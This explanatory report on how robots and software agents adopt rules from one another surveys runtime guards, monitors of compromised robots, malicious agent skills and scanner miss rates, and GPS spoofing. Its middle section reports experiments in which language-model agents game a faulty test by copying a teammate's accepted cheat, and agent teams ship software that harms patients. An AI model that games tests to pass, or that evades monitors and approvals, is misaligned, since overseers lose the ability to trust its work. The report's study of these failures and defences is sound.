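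A robot can run small checks during a mission. Chandler, Porr and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning*, built a model checker into a robot to plan routes around obstacles. When the robot had to find its way out of a dead end, it had no collisions in 45 runs, compared with three in 45 when it could look only one step ahead. Planning took 10.1 milliseconds on average and at most 18.8, well within the limit of 100. The model had 15 states and assumed that the surroundings stay still, which is not true of spreading gas or falling rubble. The rover could run a few checks of this size on the spot and leave checking its full rule library to a larger computer.

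*Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) reviews a variant that calculates the probability that a robot will meet a requirement, which the adoption formula can use. If each of four stretches of corridor has a 1% chance of a weak floor, the chance of a safe crossing is 0.99⁴, or about 96%, well below 99.5%. But somebody has to estimate the 1%, and in a damaged building that estimate may be little better than a guess.

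### Simulation before action

The rover's team can also test the rule in a simulated building. If the rule causes no failures in 600 random corridors, the team can be 95% confident that its failure rate in corridors of that kind is below 0.5%. A rule with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing, since 0.995⁶⁰⁰ is about 0.049. But if every simulated corridor has a solid floor, the 600 runs provide no evidence about holes.

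*EAST* (2026), which tests robot software by introducing faults into simulations, notes that contact forces, sensing, timing and the consequences of a failure can differ on real hardware. According to *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026), a simulated test guarantees nothing until somebody has measured the simulator's error against real outcomes. A rescue team can rarely make that measurement for a building that has just collapsed.

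Simulation can still catch many errors with little effort. In *CoEnv* (2026), a language model writes programs for robot arms, and each program first runs in a simulated copy of the workspace. The system then checks the planned movement for collisions before the real arms move. The researchers state that this reduces the risk but does not remove it, and they ran all their physical tests under human supervision, with barriers and emergency stops.

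### A trial under a simple, trusted controller

Once drone A's rule has passed these tests, the rover can try it in a real corridor under a runtime guard, which blocks unsafe actions whichever rule produced them. A common design for this guard is the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains that engineers first proposed it for safely testing new controllers and updating them during operation, a use close to the rover's. It has three parts: a complex controller that performs well but has no safety guarantee, a simple controller that engineers trust, and a monitor that decides when the simple one takes over. In the rover's trial, drone A's rule belongs to the complex controller, and the simple one backs the rover out of the corridor.

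The monitor has to act while the simple controller can still succeed. Suppose, as before, that the gas starts at 4% of the explosive limit and rises by 0.1 percentage points a second, while the rover moves at 0.2 m a second. If the rover turns back after 30 seconds, it is 6 m in and the gas is at 7%. It gets out a minute after entering, just as the gas reaches 10%. If the monitor waits for a reading of 10%, the rover is 12 m in, and the gas reaches 16% before it gets out.

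Some newer guards predict the effects of an action. *WAtcher* (2026) describes one for robot arms that generates images of how the next movement will turn out. On a benchmark of 300 questions, it caught 94.3% of unsafe cases and passed 97.0% of safe ones. It caught only 78.3% of unsafe cases when given images from a different moment instead, so the predictions do contribute. If a guard worked as well in a damaged building as this one did on the benchmark, it would miss 5.7% of disasters and cut the rover's average harm from 200 to 11.4, but *p* would still have to exceed about 0.92.

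*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) tests a version of Simplex with several backup controllers, which together can recover from more situations than one can. The aim was to keep a robot within 1 m of its path. The method kept the robot safe in simulation, but a physical robot needed extra safety margins because its movements differed from the model.

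Benjumea and colleagues used a much simpler guard on a robot for inspecting nuclear sites. When an obstacle comes within 5 cm, their verified agent requests a stop, and a second program replaces every movement command with a speed of zero. They proved that in a model of this second program, a stop request always overrides the navigation software. In simulation the guard intervened often, even after they adjusted the navigation to avoid unsafe routes. In the laboratory they moved obstacles during the mission, and the robot stopped every time it detected one within 5 cm.

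Their guard has weaknesses that would matter to the rover. A robot moving at half a metre a second covers 5 cm in a tenth of a second, and the proof doesn't show that it reacts that fast. The guard and the navigation software shared one laser scanner, so a single fault could disable both. Benjumea and colleagues also point out that stopping is not always safe, because the robot may halt next to a hazard. In a corridor filling with gas, the rover's simple controller should therefore back out instead of stopping.

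A received rule must not be able to change the guard. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* warns that self-improving robots keep rewriting the software around the model, which is the part developers control. Only five of the 41 works compared in one part of that survey were safety guardrails. Liu and colleagues add that overcautious guards cause frequent false stops, and that a language model used as a judge may share the planner's weaknesses if the planner runs on the same model.

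Good behaviour during a trial may not last. Halasz and Buhnova recall the car makers whose software detected emissions tests and changed how the engine ran. If a rule contains a condition such as "after 16:00", anyone who reads it can see that a morning trial won't test that condition. Such a condition is much harder to find inside a neural network. Halasz and Buhnova recommend relaxing safeguards gradually as trust grows, while keeping some even at the highest level. The rover could start at low speed in one wide corridor whose floor it has scanned, while the rest of the team keeps its existing rules.

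### Expiry and the record

Even a rule that passes its trial needs an expiry time. Drone A's rule should lapse at 15:00 at the latest, when the drone's authorisation ends, and earlier if conditions in the building are changing quickly.

The rover's record should contain both drone A's original signed message and the version the rover now uses, because the drone's signature does not cover the conditions the rover added. The record should also list everyone who passed the rule on, the test results, and every conclusion the rover has drawn from the rule, so that the rover can withdraw those conclusions along with the rule.

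*TRACE* (2026) checks an agent's stored information for revocation and age just before the agent reuses it. The rover could do the same each time drone A's rule applies, so that a revocation received at noon takes effect at the next corridor. These checks may also reject useful items whose records are incomplete, so *TRACE* recommends that systems show the reason for each rejection and give authorised users a way to recover.

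### Choosing between rival rules

The rover may receive two acceptable rules for the same decision. Suppose drone A recommends entering below 10% of the explosive limit, while drones B and C recommend 5%. Bergstra and Burgess (2014), in *Promises, Impositions, and other Directionals*, give a set of rules for a similar choice, in which an agent picks between computer programs that others have promised are suitable for a task. The agent rates its trust in each of the others on a five-point scale from −2 (strong distrust) to 2 (strong trust). It installs a program only if its trust in whoever vouches for the program is above 0. If it has installed several programs for the same task, it chooses as follows:

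1. It uses the program vouched for by the agent it trusts most.
2. If equally trusted agents back different programs, it adds up its trust in all the supporters of each program and takes the higher total.
3. If the totals are also equal, it takes the program with the most recent promise from one of the most trusted agents.

If the rover has a trust level of 2 for drones A and B and 1 for drone C, the first step ends in a tie. In the second step, the 10% rule totals 2 and the 5% rule totals 3, so the rover uses the 5% rule.

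Under this method, a distrusted drone can hurt a rule by supporting it. If the rover distrusts a fourth drone at −2 and that drone also vouches for the 5% rule, that rule's total falls to 1 and the 10% rule wins. As with second-hand trust, a distrusted drone's support should not count against a rule, so the rover should ignore negative values in the sum. It should also count drones B and C as one supporter if drone C only repeated what drone B sent.

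The order of successes and failures can also affect the choice. In Bergstra and Burgess's examples, a program that works raises trust in its supporter by one point, and a program that fails lowers it by one. If an agent's trust starts at 1 and it first sees a failure, its trust drops to 0 and it refuses the supporter's next program. If it sees a success before the failure, its trust rises to 2 and then falls back to 1, so it accepts the next program. Bergstra and Burgess acknowledge that analysing whether their rules are consistent and complete is a significant problem in itself.

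When one mistake would be much worse than the other, the rover's trust in each rule's supporters is a poor basis for the final choice. If both rules pass the tests, the rover should prefer the one that does less damage if it is wrong. Here that is the 5% rule, which may delay the rover but is less likely to lead it into dangerous gas.

### Should only humans approve rules?

A simpler policy is to accept a rule from another machine only if a person has approved it. This has a lot in its favour, because an operator may notice a missing condition even if nobody put it on the rover's list of requirements, whereas most of the automatic tests depend on somebody having foreseen the danger. Liu and colleagues identify incomplete safety rules as the main bottleneck in checking robots' plans.

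Ciliberto and colleagues object that requiring a person to approve every action defeats much of the purpose of delegation. The objection is weaker when the person approves rules instead, since one approval can cover fifty corridors. If reviewing a rule takes five minutes and approving a single corridor takes one, the operator saves time from the sixth corridor on.

A rover that loses contact must wait if it has no approved rule for its situation. With good software, however, a rover can travel far without constant guidance. Chandler and colleagues report that by October 2024, NASA's Perseverance rover had covered 90% of a 32.1 km journey on Mars by autonomous navigation. That software came from its own engineers, so this is better evidence for preparing good rules in advance than for accepting rules from other machines.

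The adoption formula shows how much losing contact strengthens the case for adopting a rule. If the alternative is to stand still while people are trapped, the benefit of entering a corridor might be 10 units instead of 1. The required probability then falls from 0.995 to 200/210, or about 0.952. A few successful rules from the same drone would still justify far less confidence than that. Lowering the threshold automatically when contact is lost would also be dangerous, because an attacker could then make the rover less careful by jamming the radio.

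Several arrangements reduce the need to choose between the two policies. The operator can approve the form of a rule before the mission and let the machines fill in values within fixed limits, such as a gas threshold between 3% and 7%. A robot can also ask for help only when it is unsure. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* describes a robot planner called KnowNo, in which a language model scores the possible next actions. If just one action scores above a threshold, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks the user to choose. The developers set the threshold from examples with known correct actions, so that the robot succeeds as often as the user requires.

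A received rule can also serve as advice. Bergstra and Burgess define a suggestion as an option that the receiver may or may not carry out, and a proposal as a suggestion that the sender considers fruitful for itself or for the receiver. A proposal that is good for drone A may therefore not be good for the rover. In AgentSpeak, the rover could store drone A's rule as a belief about what the drone recommends. Vieira and colleagues note that an agent's own plans determine whether it acts on a message, so the rover's designers would decide what the recommendation may affect. They might let it set the order in which the rover visits corridors but keep the existing rules for entry. Bad advice would then waste time, but it could not send the rover into a corridor without approval.

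There is some evidence that robots can benefit from advice of this kind. In *ASPIRE* (2026), a software agent that wrote programs for a real robot could consult skills learned in simulation on a different robot. The real robot kept its own perception and control software, and the agent still had to adapt each program through real trials. With the skills, success at lifting a soda can rose from 65% to 95%, and the agent processed almost ten times less text. On a drawer task, the agent reached 55% success with the skills, but without them it used more text and never produced a working program. The robot succeeded at placing a bowl either way, and the skills only saved effort. These were a few tasks in which a failed attempt did little harm, so they show that advice can help a robot learn faster, but not that it is safe to follow in a corridor with leaking gas.

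## Evidence from software agents that copy rules and habits

Most evidence on how machines adopt one another's behavior comes from software agents that run on language models, not from robots. Researchers can run thousands of these agents, and the agents already exchange skills (folders of instructions and scripts) through public collections. These collections give some idea of how often a shared rule is harmful.

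### How many shared skills are harmful

In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 31,132 skills from two marketplaces and found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of them. Their software first searched each skill for suspicious patterns, such as code that sends data to an outside address. A language model then read the 12,847 skills flagged by this search and judged 8,126 of them vulnerable. On 200 skills that two researchers had labelled by hand, 86.7% of the system's alarms were correct, and it found 82.5% of the vulnerable skills.

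Their figure for likely malicious intent, 5.2%, is less direct. Liu, Wang and colleagues graded the patterns by severity in advance and counted every skill that contained a pattern from the top grade, such as deliberately obscured code. They didn't judge each author's intent, and they say their method can't reliably distinguish malice from carelessness. It flagged 67.4% of security-testing skills, which often need to do things that look dangerous.

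Some of the same researchers then required much stronger evidence in *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). They used pattern matching to select 4,287 candidates from 98,380 skills. They ran each candidate in an isolated environment stocked with fake passwords and recorded what it read, executed and sent. 762 candidates did something suspicious. Two researchers reviewed all of these and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the full collection.

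This is a lower bound, because the other 94,093 skills never ran and each run lasted at most a minute. In a sample of the unconfirmed candidates, 1.9% were attacks the trial had missed, which suggests about 78 more among all 4,130. Another 93.2% contained code that runs only under a condition that did not occur during the trial. The rover's trial of a received rule can likewise miss behavior that depends on conditions absent from the trial.

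The count of 157 also depends on how "malicious" is defined. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) reviewed the same skills in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* and found clear intent to harm the user in only 95, though the registries had removed all 157 after the first team reported them.

Much of the gap between one in four and one in six hundred comes from counting different things. Pandey and colleagues measured what a skill could do separately from what its author seemed to want. Of 6,309 skills, 70% had at least one consequential capability, such as running commands, but only 5.4% were judged suspicious or malicious. About a third of the skills with signs of a threat were openly tools for offensive security.

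In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) examined 2,887 skills that two scanners had both flagged. They had a language model compare each skill with the software project it came from, and only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. Many of the original alarms were probably false, but the other skills are not proven harmless, because an attacker could write a convincing project around a harmful skill.

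Copies also distort the totals. One actor published 54.1% of the 157 confirmed skills. Guo, Jia and colleagues collected 703 malicious skills in *MalSkillBench* (2026), 81% of them from two accounts, and Yang and colleagues were left with 193 after removing duplicates. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports 76 malicious skills confirmed by hand on the marketplace ClawHub, but it counts republished copies separately and leaves many flagged skills unreviewed.

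Other studies with human reviewers also reported fairly small numbers. *MalSkills* (2026) confirmed 400 of the 620 skills its detector had flagged in a large collection, including 262 in three registries that already scanned for harmful skills. In *Scan Before You Install* (2026), three independent analysts confirmed 41 distinct vulnerabilities in a collection of 2,197 skills. Eight of these could bypass a required approval, as drone A's corridor rule does.

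The main lesson for the rover is to distinguish between rules that could do harm and rules that are meant to. Almost any useful rule about entering corridors could do harm in the wrong conditions, so the rover can't reject a rule for that reason alone.

### What automatic scanners miss

Yang and colleagues tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills. The table gives each scanner's results with the language model that worked best for it overall.

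| Scanner | How it decides | Malicious skills missed | Benign skills blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own rules | Fixed rules | 92.6% | 0% |
| skillscan-security | Fixed rules | 14.9% | 50.4% |
| skill-scanner | Fixed rules | 63.9% | 12.0% |
| skill-scanner | Rules and a language model | 4.9% | 17.8% |
| SkillSpector | Fixed rules | 48.0% | 17.3% |
| SkillSpector | Rules and a language model | 5.8% | 22.2% |
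| AI-Infra-Guard | Language-model agent | 13.9% | 8.5% |
| skill-vetter | Language-model agent | 7.0% | 6.3% |

Language models help scanners a great deal, but even a good scanner produces mostly false alarms when harmful skills are rare. If 160 of every 100,000 skills were malicious, which is close to the share that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed, skill-vetter would catch about 149 of them and block about 6,290 harmless skills at the error rates in the table. Only 2.3% of its alarms would be correct. The real share of correct alarms may be higher, because some of the benign skills in the test closely resembled malicious ones. Still, SkillSpector marks 45.8% of the skills that Yang and colleagues collected from ClawHub as not recommended for installation.

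Many false alarms came from ignoring what a skill is for. The largest group, 36% of those examined, concerned access to passwords, keys or local files. In one case, a scanner blocked a skill for making phone calls because it sent its key to the service that issued it, which is how the skill logs in. Bordini and colleagues' complaint about plans with no stated goal applies here, since a checker can't determine whether an action serves a rule's purpose if that purpose isn't stated.

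The misses are more worrying, because skill-vetter had usually found the problem and then dismissed it. This happened in 151 of the 177 cases in which it missed a malicious skill, across three language models. If one of the rover's tests shows that a rule has no condition about the floor, ordinary program code should therefore block the rule until somebody adds the condition, and a language model should not be able to dismiss the finding.

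Scanners also disagree about which skills to flag. When Holzbauer and colleagues compared five scanners on the same 27,111 skills, at least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them, but all five flagged only 33. Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, found much the same with three scanners and 67,453 skills. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills, but 81.9% of those were flagged by only one. All three flagged 468, compared with about 167 expected by chance if the scanners had flagged skills independently.

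Koc and colleagues, who include people from ClawHub's operator and from SkillSpector's maker, NVIDIA, explain that the scanners look for different dangers. VirusTotal, which checks files with many antivirus programs, flagged 72.8% of the skills that the registry's automatic review had judged malicious. SkillSpector, which assesses a skill's instructions and capabilities, flagged 6.8% of those, but 75.3% of the skills judged suspicious. The review's verdicts came from a language model, so these figures show how the scanners differ but not which is right.

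A majority vote would work badly with such scanners because they check for different things. If only VirusTotal detected a piece of malware, the other two would outvote it. Rejecting every skill that any scanner flags avoids this but would exclude 52.8% of the collection. The rover's adoption tests also check different things, such as authority, units or the floor, so a rule should have to pass all of them. This is practical only if each test rarely rejects a good rule.

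A detector's score on one set of examples may not hold for another. In tests by Guo and colleagues, the share of malicious skills that VirusTotal caught changed by up to 66 percentage points depending on the examples used. A newer detector by Ou, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLLITE*, scored 0.905 and 0.966 on two benchmarks made up mostly of constructed examples, but 0.807 on malicious skills found in public registries. The score combines misses and false alarms, and 1 is perfect.

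### Copying a teammate's accepted cheat

Bad behavior can also spread without an attacker or anyone sending a rule. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in agents that earn a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how their work is graded, which is called reward hacking. The study ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six commercial language models, and Vaid recorded the design and predictions of each experiment before running it.

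Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests for its code. One test required a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed it. Agents were instructed not to write code that singled out particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task as specified. An agent cheated if it made its code pass the faulty test. Agents in teams could also open a record of their teammates' code. An automatic check labelled each entry "accepted" if it passed the tests and "rejected" if it didn't.

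When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, 94% of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Every agent that cheated in the first experiment wrote its own code, so the agents copied the method rather than the text.

In the first round, when the record was still empty and agents had no example to copy, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team's instructions saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted. Of the lone agents given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who were not given it.

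Models differed widely in how often they copied a cheat, though fourteen of the experiments used only one model, gpt-5.6-luna. In later experiments, a single accepted cheat in the record raised gpt-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86% and gpt-5.6-terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so a model that resists in one setting may not resist in another.

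Rejecting the cheat had a surprisingly weak effect. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line was added to say that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the submissions and approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents (34%) that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated.

Vaid offers two explanations. The "accepted" label may work as permission, which fits the finding that agents copied the same cheat much more often with the label than without it. The record may also show agents how to cheat, because the cheat is the only code in view that passes every test. That would explain why agents copied rejected cheats. If this second explanation is correct, a team may have to delete a bad example from its shared record instead of just marking it as bad, but nobody has yet tested whether deletion stops the spread.

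Warnings from honest teammates worked much better before a cheat was labelled as accepted than after. When an agent warned the team chat about the faulty test, 20% of its teammates copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one labelled as accepted. Repeating the warning also helped. With one unlabelled cheat in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

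To test how far cheating spreads, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the previous code of six neighbours, with no labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. On the first problem, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but ended at 12% when the honest agents posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. But none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

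The habit could carry over to new work. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem later in the same conversation, even though the record for that problem was empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. The difference almost disappeared, at 39% against 32%, when the new problem went to a fresh agent that received only notes from its predecessor.

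### Teams that check less

Teams of software agents can check less than one agent working alone, even though teammates might be expected to catch one another's bad habits. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found this in *Aligning AI Teams*, when they compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all using the same Claude model.

One task was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below 1,000 dollars per patient. It could not do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so it had to treat at least 27 at 4,000 dollars each and discharge the other 73 at 500 dollars each:

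*(27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = 1,445 dollars per patient*

The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost. With Mythos Preview, the software's detection rate for sepsis was 59 percentage points lower when teams wrote it than when single agents did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, and 1 and 5 points for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points. A model's results when working alone, or on one team task, thus do not reliably predict how a team of its copies will behave on another task.

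Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each agent kept to its own part of the program, and teams were less likely to test the assembled program, discover that it harmed patients, or try to fix it. On the sepsis task, differences in these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. The link was weaker on the news task.

Several obvious remedies were unreliable, including a group chat and having agents review one another's work, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and to make one programmer safety lead, with authority to change any part of it. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to the level of single agents with every model. On the news task, it only partly closed the gap for one model, Opus 4.6. A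 similar combination worked best when teams using Opus 4.1 wrote consulting proposals. The researchers tested only Claude models.

The authority to stop harmful behaviour probably matters as much as attention to it. Vaid describes a study by Paglieri and colleagues in which agents reported a cheat to their group but could not stop it. In a rescue team, a drone that notices a dangerous habit should be able to suspend it for everyone until the operator decides.

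### How far this applies to robots

The agents in Vaid's experiments were genuine team members running unmodified models. If they had signed every entry in the record, all the signatures would have been valid. Attestation would also have found nothing wrong. No agent sent anything like AgentSpeak's "tell-how" message, so an acceptance function for incoming plans would never have run. The record contained only true statements about what teammates had written and whether the check had accepted it.

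A rescue team could have an equivalent of the faulty test. Suppose its software marks a corridor as searched when a machine reaches the far end. Drone A starts flying too fast for its camera to detect a person lying under rubble, but the shared log still shows each corridor as searched. Drones B and C read the log and speed up too. The team is now missing survivors, although no drone has falsified the log or sent the others a rule.

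Whether this would happen depends on how the robots make decisions. If the rover runs AgentSpeak, reading the log gives it new beliefs but leaves its plan library unchanged, so it won't imitate drone A unless someone has written a plan for doing so. A rover that plans with a language model lacks this protection, because the log, its instructions and its teammates' examples all enter the same context. Huang and colleagues have seen honest robots of this kind repeat an outsider's claims as if they were status reports. Robots that learn from their teammates' recorded experience could also pick up bad habits from it.

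The 94% figure itself should not be applied to robots. Vaid used only programming problems on which honest work always failed, and that pressure seems to have encouraged cheating. When agents saw six honest teammates fail, 14% of them cheated even though they had seen no example of cheating. A rover can usually succeed by searching a corridor honestly. Differences between bodies also prevent some copying. A tracked rover can't imitate a drone's flight, although it could imitate the habit of not asking the operator. But a team of four has no distant members, and if all of them read the same log, one bad example reaches everyone at once.

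Vaid recommends that a system label work as accepted only after it passes tests the agents can't see. In the building, the operator could review the camera footage from a few randomly chosen corridors before the log marks any of them as searched. The log given to a language-model planner could also include only observations about the corridors, leaving out how each machine got permission to enter. A runtime guard still protects the rover from some copied habits, such as driving towards a hole, but it won't detect a careless search, because that doesn't endanger the rover.

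Copied habits are also hard to retract. If the operator discovers that drone A's searches were worthless, the rover's record of adopted rules will contain nothing from drone A to remove. Fresh agents in Vaid's experiment differed only slightly, so one possible remedy is to restart the rover's planner with only notes that the operator has reviewed. That result comes from one model and one type of task, so the operator should also have the rover repeat its search of any corridor it covered after the habit began.

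## Spoofing and failure during a joint mission

A machine that has passed every check can still start sending wrong data in the middle of a mission. Suppose drone B hovers outside the building and reports a survivor 12 m to its north-east. The rover adds this offset to the position that drone B broadcasts and sets off. A nearby transmitter that imitates navigation satellites could make the broadcast position wrong by 30 m. The rover may then search the wrong wing, even though drone B measured the offset correctly and no attacker controls it.

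### An honest drone with a false position

A satellite receiver calculates its position from very weak signals. FAA's *GPS Interference*, a briefing from the US aviation regulator, explains that the GPS signals civil aircraft use have no authentication and that most devices accept what they receive without checking it. When Drone B accepts a spoofed signal, it signs the false position with its own valid key. Aircraft have the same weakness. According to *Recognising, mitigating and adapting to GNSS interference (jamming or spoofing)* from CASA, the Australian regulator, satellite navigation is the only source of the positions that aircraft broadcast through ADS-B, the system that lets controllers and other aircraft follow them.

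Jamming drowns out satellite signals. It is easier to notice than spoofing because the receiver usually loses its position altogether. *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (Harding, 2026) reports that jamming near the Strait of Hormuz affects up to 1,000 ships a day, and that shipping companies are retraining crews in traditional navigation. Spoofing is more dangerous for a team because the receiver keeps supplying positions that look normal.

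The best-documented case with a drone is a test at White Sands, New Mexico, on 19 June 2012. Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012) describe in *Drone Hack* how they sent false GPS signals to their university's own drone from 620 m away, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security. The autopilot was holding the drone in a hover about 18 m above the ground. The false signals shifted the position it calculated, so it moved the drone the opposite way to correct an error that did not exist. In the last three trials, the drone dropped towards the ground. It measured its height with an altimeter, but its software also used the vertical speed from GPS, which misled it. A second sensor therefore helps only if the false signal can't influence the result through another input.

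Spoofing has since become common. OPSGROUP's *Technical Guide GPS Spoofing* (2024) counts about 300 affected flights a day in January 2024 and about 1,500 by August. Spoofing may also have caused the container ship MSC Antonia to run aground off Jeddah. Maritime Risk International's *Spoofing grounding* (2025) reports that the ship's broadcast position had made large jumps beforehand, once to about 80 km inland. Several analysts blame spoofing, but Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* notes that the shipping company had not confirmed this.

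*Observations of Spoofing* (2026) describes two signs of spoofing in aircraft broadcasts. Several aircraft may report nearly the same position at the same time, or one aircraft's reported position may jump further than it could have flown. The rover can apply the same tests. If drone B flies at no more than 15 m/s and its reported position moves 60 m in one second, that position is false. But an error that grows by 1 m a second also reaches 60 m in a minute, without ever breaking the speed limit. To catch that, the team needs a position estimate that doesn't depend on satellites, for example from a camera that recognises a landmark.

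Drone B is an honest but mistaken member, so the operator shouldn't cancel its keys. The team should stop using drone B's positions and everything calculated from them, including the survivor's location. It can still use reports that don't depend on those positions, such as an image of smoke.

### A taxi fleet with vehicles that never arrive

A compromised machine can also falsify its position. Francos, Garces and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems*, studied how this affects a fleet that takes its orders from a central server. They simulated 35 honest vehicles within 1.5 km of the centre of San Francisco's financial district, on a network of 1,026 junctions, with demand estimated from real taxi records. Each run covered two days in one-minute steps, and most results are averages over 100 runs.

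Every minute, the server matched vehicles with waiting passengers to keep total travel time low. It could reassign passengers who had not yet been picked up, and a request expired if the passenger waited too long. The compromised vehicles reported false positions close to waiting passengers, were assigned to them and never came. To look less suspicious, they kept each false position within a set distance of the true one, usually 10% or 50% of the longest route across the network.

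Thirty-five honest vehicles could keep up with demand. Adding one compromised vehicle made the total of waiting and cancelled requests grow without levelling off, provided that vehicle could report a false position far enough away.

The researchers' defence is a monitor that combines two kinds of evidence. For position evidence, each vehicle gets a score from 0 to 1 every minute for how genuine its location data look. The researchers based these scores on real recordings of normal and spoofed GPS, with about 158,000 observations from a drone and 69,000 from ground vehicles. The monitor averages the last 67 scores and classes the vehicle as follows:

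- below 0.673: adversarial;
- above 0.763: cooperative;
- in between: suspect.

The upper limit is the average score in normal operation. A quarter of normal scores fall below the lower limit, but an average of 67 such scores rarely does.

Small lies are hard to detect this way because the expected score falls only in proportion to the size of the lie:

*expected score = honest average − displacement × (honest average − attack average)*

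Displacement is the distance between a vehicle's true and reported positions, as a share of the longest route. If the honest average is 0.763 and the displacement is 10%, the expected score would be about 0.687 even if the attack average were zero. That is still above 0.673, so a vehicle with this displacement will usually stay in service if it is judged on position evidence alone.

The behavioural evidence uses the same Beta formula as the rover's trust scores, but in smaller steps. A pickup adds 0.25 to the confirmed count. The refuted count rises by 0.25 if a request expires while the vehicle is assigned to it, and by 0.25 if the vehicle was due to reach a passenger before the request ended but didn't pick them up. The monitor classes a vehicle as adversarial when its score is 0.1 or less and the evidence is strong enough. A vehicle that never picks anyone up needs at least 32 penalties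 to get there:

*1 / (1 + 1 + 32 × 0.25) = 0.1*

The monitor permanently removes a vehicle if either kind of evidence counts against it. A vehicle must pass on both kinds to count as cooperative. Any other vehicle still in service is a suspect and continues to receive passengers.

The monitor that combined position and behavioural evidence left fewer compromised vehicles in service than either kind of evidence alone. It also gave the lowest total of waiting requests and all cancellations so far. Position evidence caught some compromised vehicles early. Behavioural evidence took longer but caught those that stayed close to their true positions. Used alone, behavioural evidence removed no honest vehicles.

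An attacker that sometimes does its job would be harder to catch. Under the formula, a vehicle's trust never falls to 0.1 if it makes one pickup for every nine penalties. Francos and colleagues did not test such attackers. The simulated monitor also had the true positions for comparison, while a real one would need an independent source of position data. A traffic jam or a broken radio can make an honest vehicle look uncooperative. A drone on a one-hour search may receive only a dozen tasks, so a rescue team can't wait for 32 penalties. If each failure counted as 1 instead of 0.25, eight would be enough, but an honest drone's trust would also be more likely to fall to 0.1 after a run of bad luck.

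### Why planning ahead can do worse

Francos and colleagues also tested a server that plans ahead using a method called rollout. The server starts from the simple matching and considers changes to one vehicle's action at a time. It simulates each option over the next ten minutes or more, under at least 100 samples of likely demand, and picks the one with the lowest average cost. With an honest fleet, this normally improves on the simple matching. But the simulation assumes that every vehicle carries out its orders, so it overestimates the fleet's capacity when a bad member goes undetected.

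Suppose the rover and drone B have ten minutes to search corridors, and drone B is secretly compromised. The rover can either search the nearest corridors or drive to the far wing and leave the near ones to drone B. The table gives the number of corridors searched.

| Plan | If drone B does its part | If drone B does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Rover searches the nearest corridors | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 |
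| Rover drives to the far wing | 1 + 3 = 4 | 1 |

A planner that trusts drone B chooses the far wing and gets one corridor, while a simpler policy that always sends the rover to the nearest corridor gets two. Planning ahead often means giving up something now for a later benefit, and here that benefit depended on drone B.

In the taxi simulations, planning without a monitor could do worse than simple matching, and cancellations kept accumulating. Removing the bad vehicles let planning recover only if it looked far enough ahead. Service could remain unstable after the removals with a horizon of 10 minutes, but stabilised with 20. Spare capacity also helped. With 49 honest vehicles, one compromised vehicle and a horizon of 30 minutes, planning left fewer passengers waiting and had fewer cancellations than simple matching when both used the monitor.

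The planner still relies on suspects until the monitor removes them. A cautious rescue team could instead leave a suspect's future work out of its plans but accept any finished work that another machine can check. If the suspect is honest, the team loses some efficiency.

### Recognising a peer that breaks the rules

When machines share rules of movement, a single violation can be enough to cast doubt on a machine, whereas evidence from completed tasks builds up slowly. *Distributed Intrusion Detection for the Security of Societies of Robots* (Fagiolini, Dini and Bicchi, 2011) considers robots such as warehouse forklifts that must give way to any forklift approaching from the right. Each robot checks its neighbours' movements against the rules. A robot that breaks them counts as an intruder, whether it has a fault or someone has reprogrammed it.

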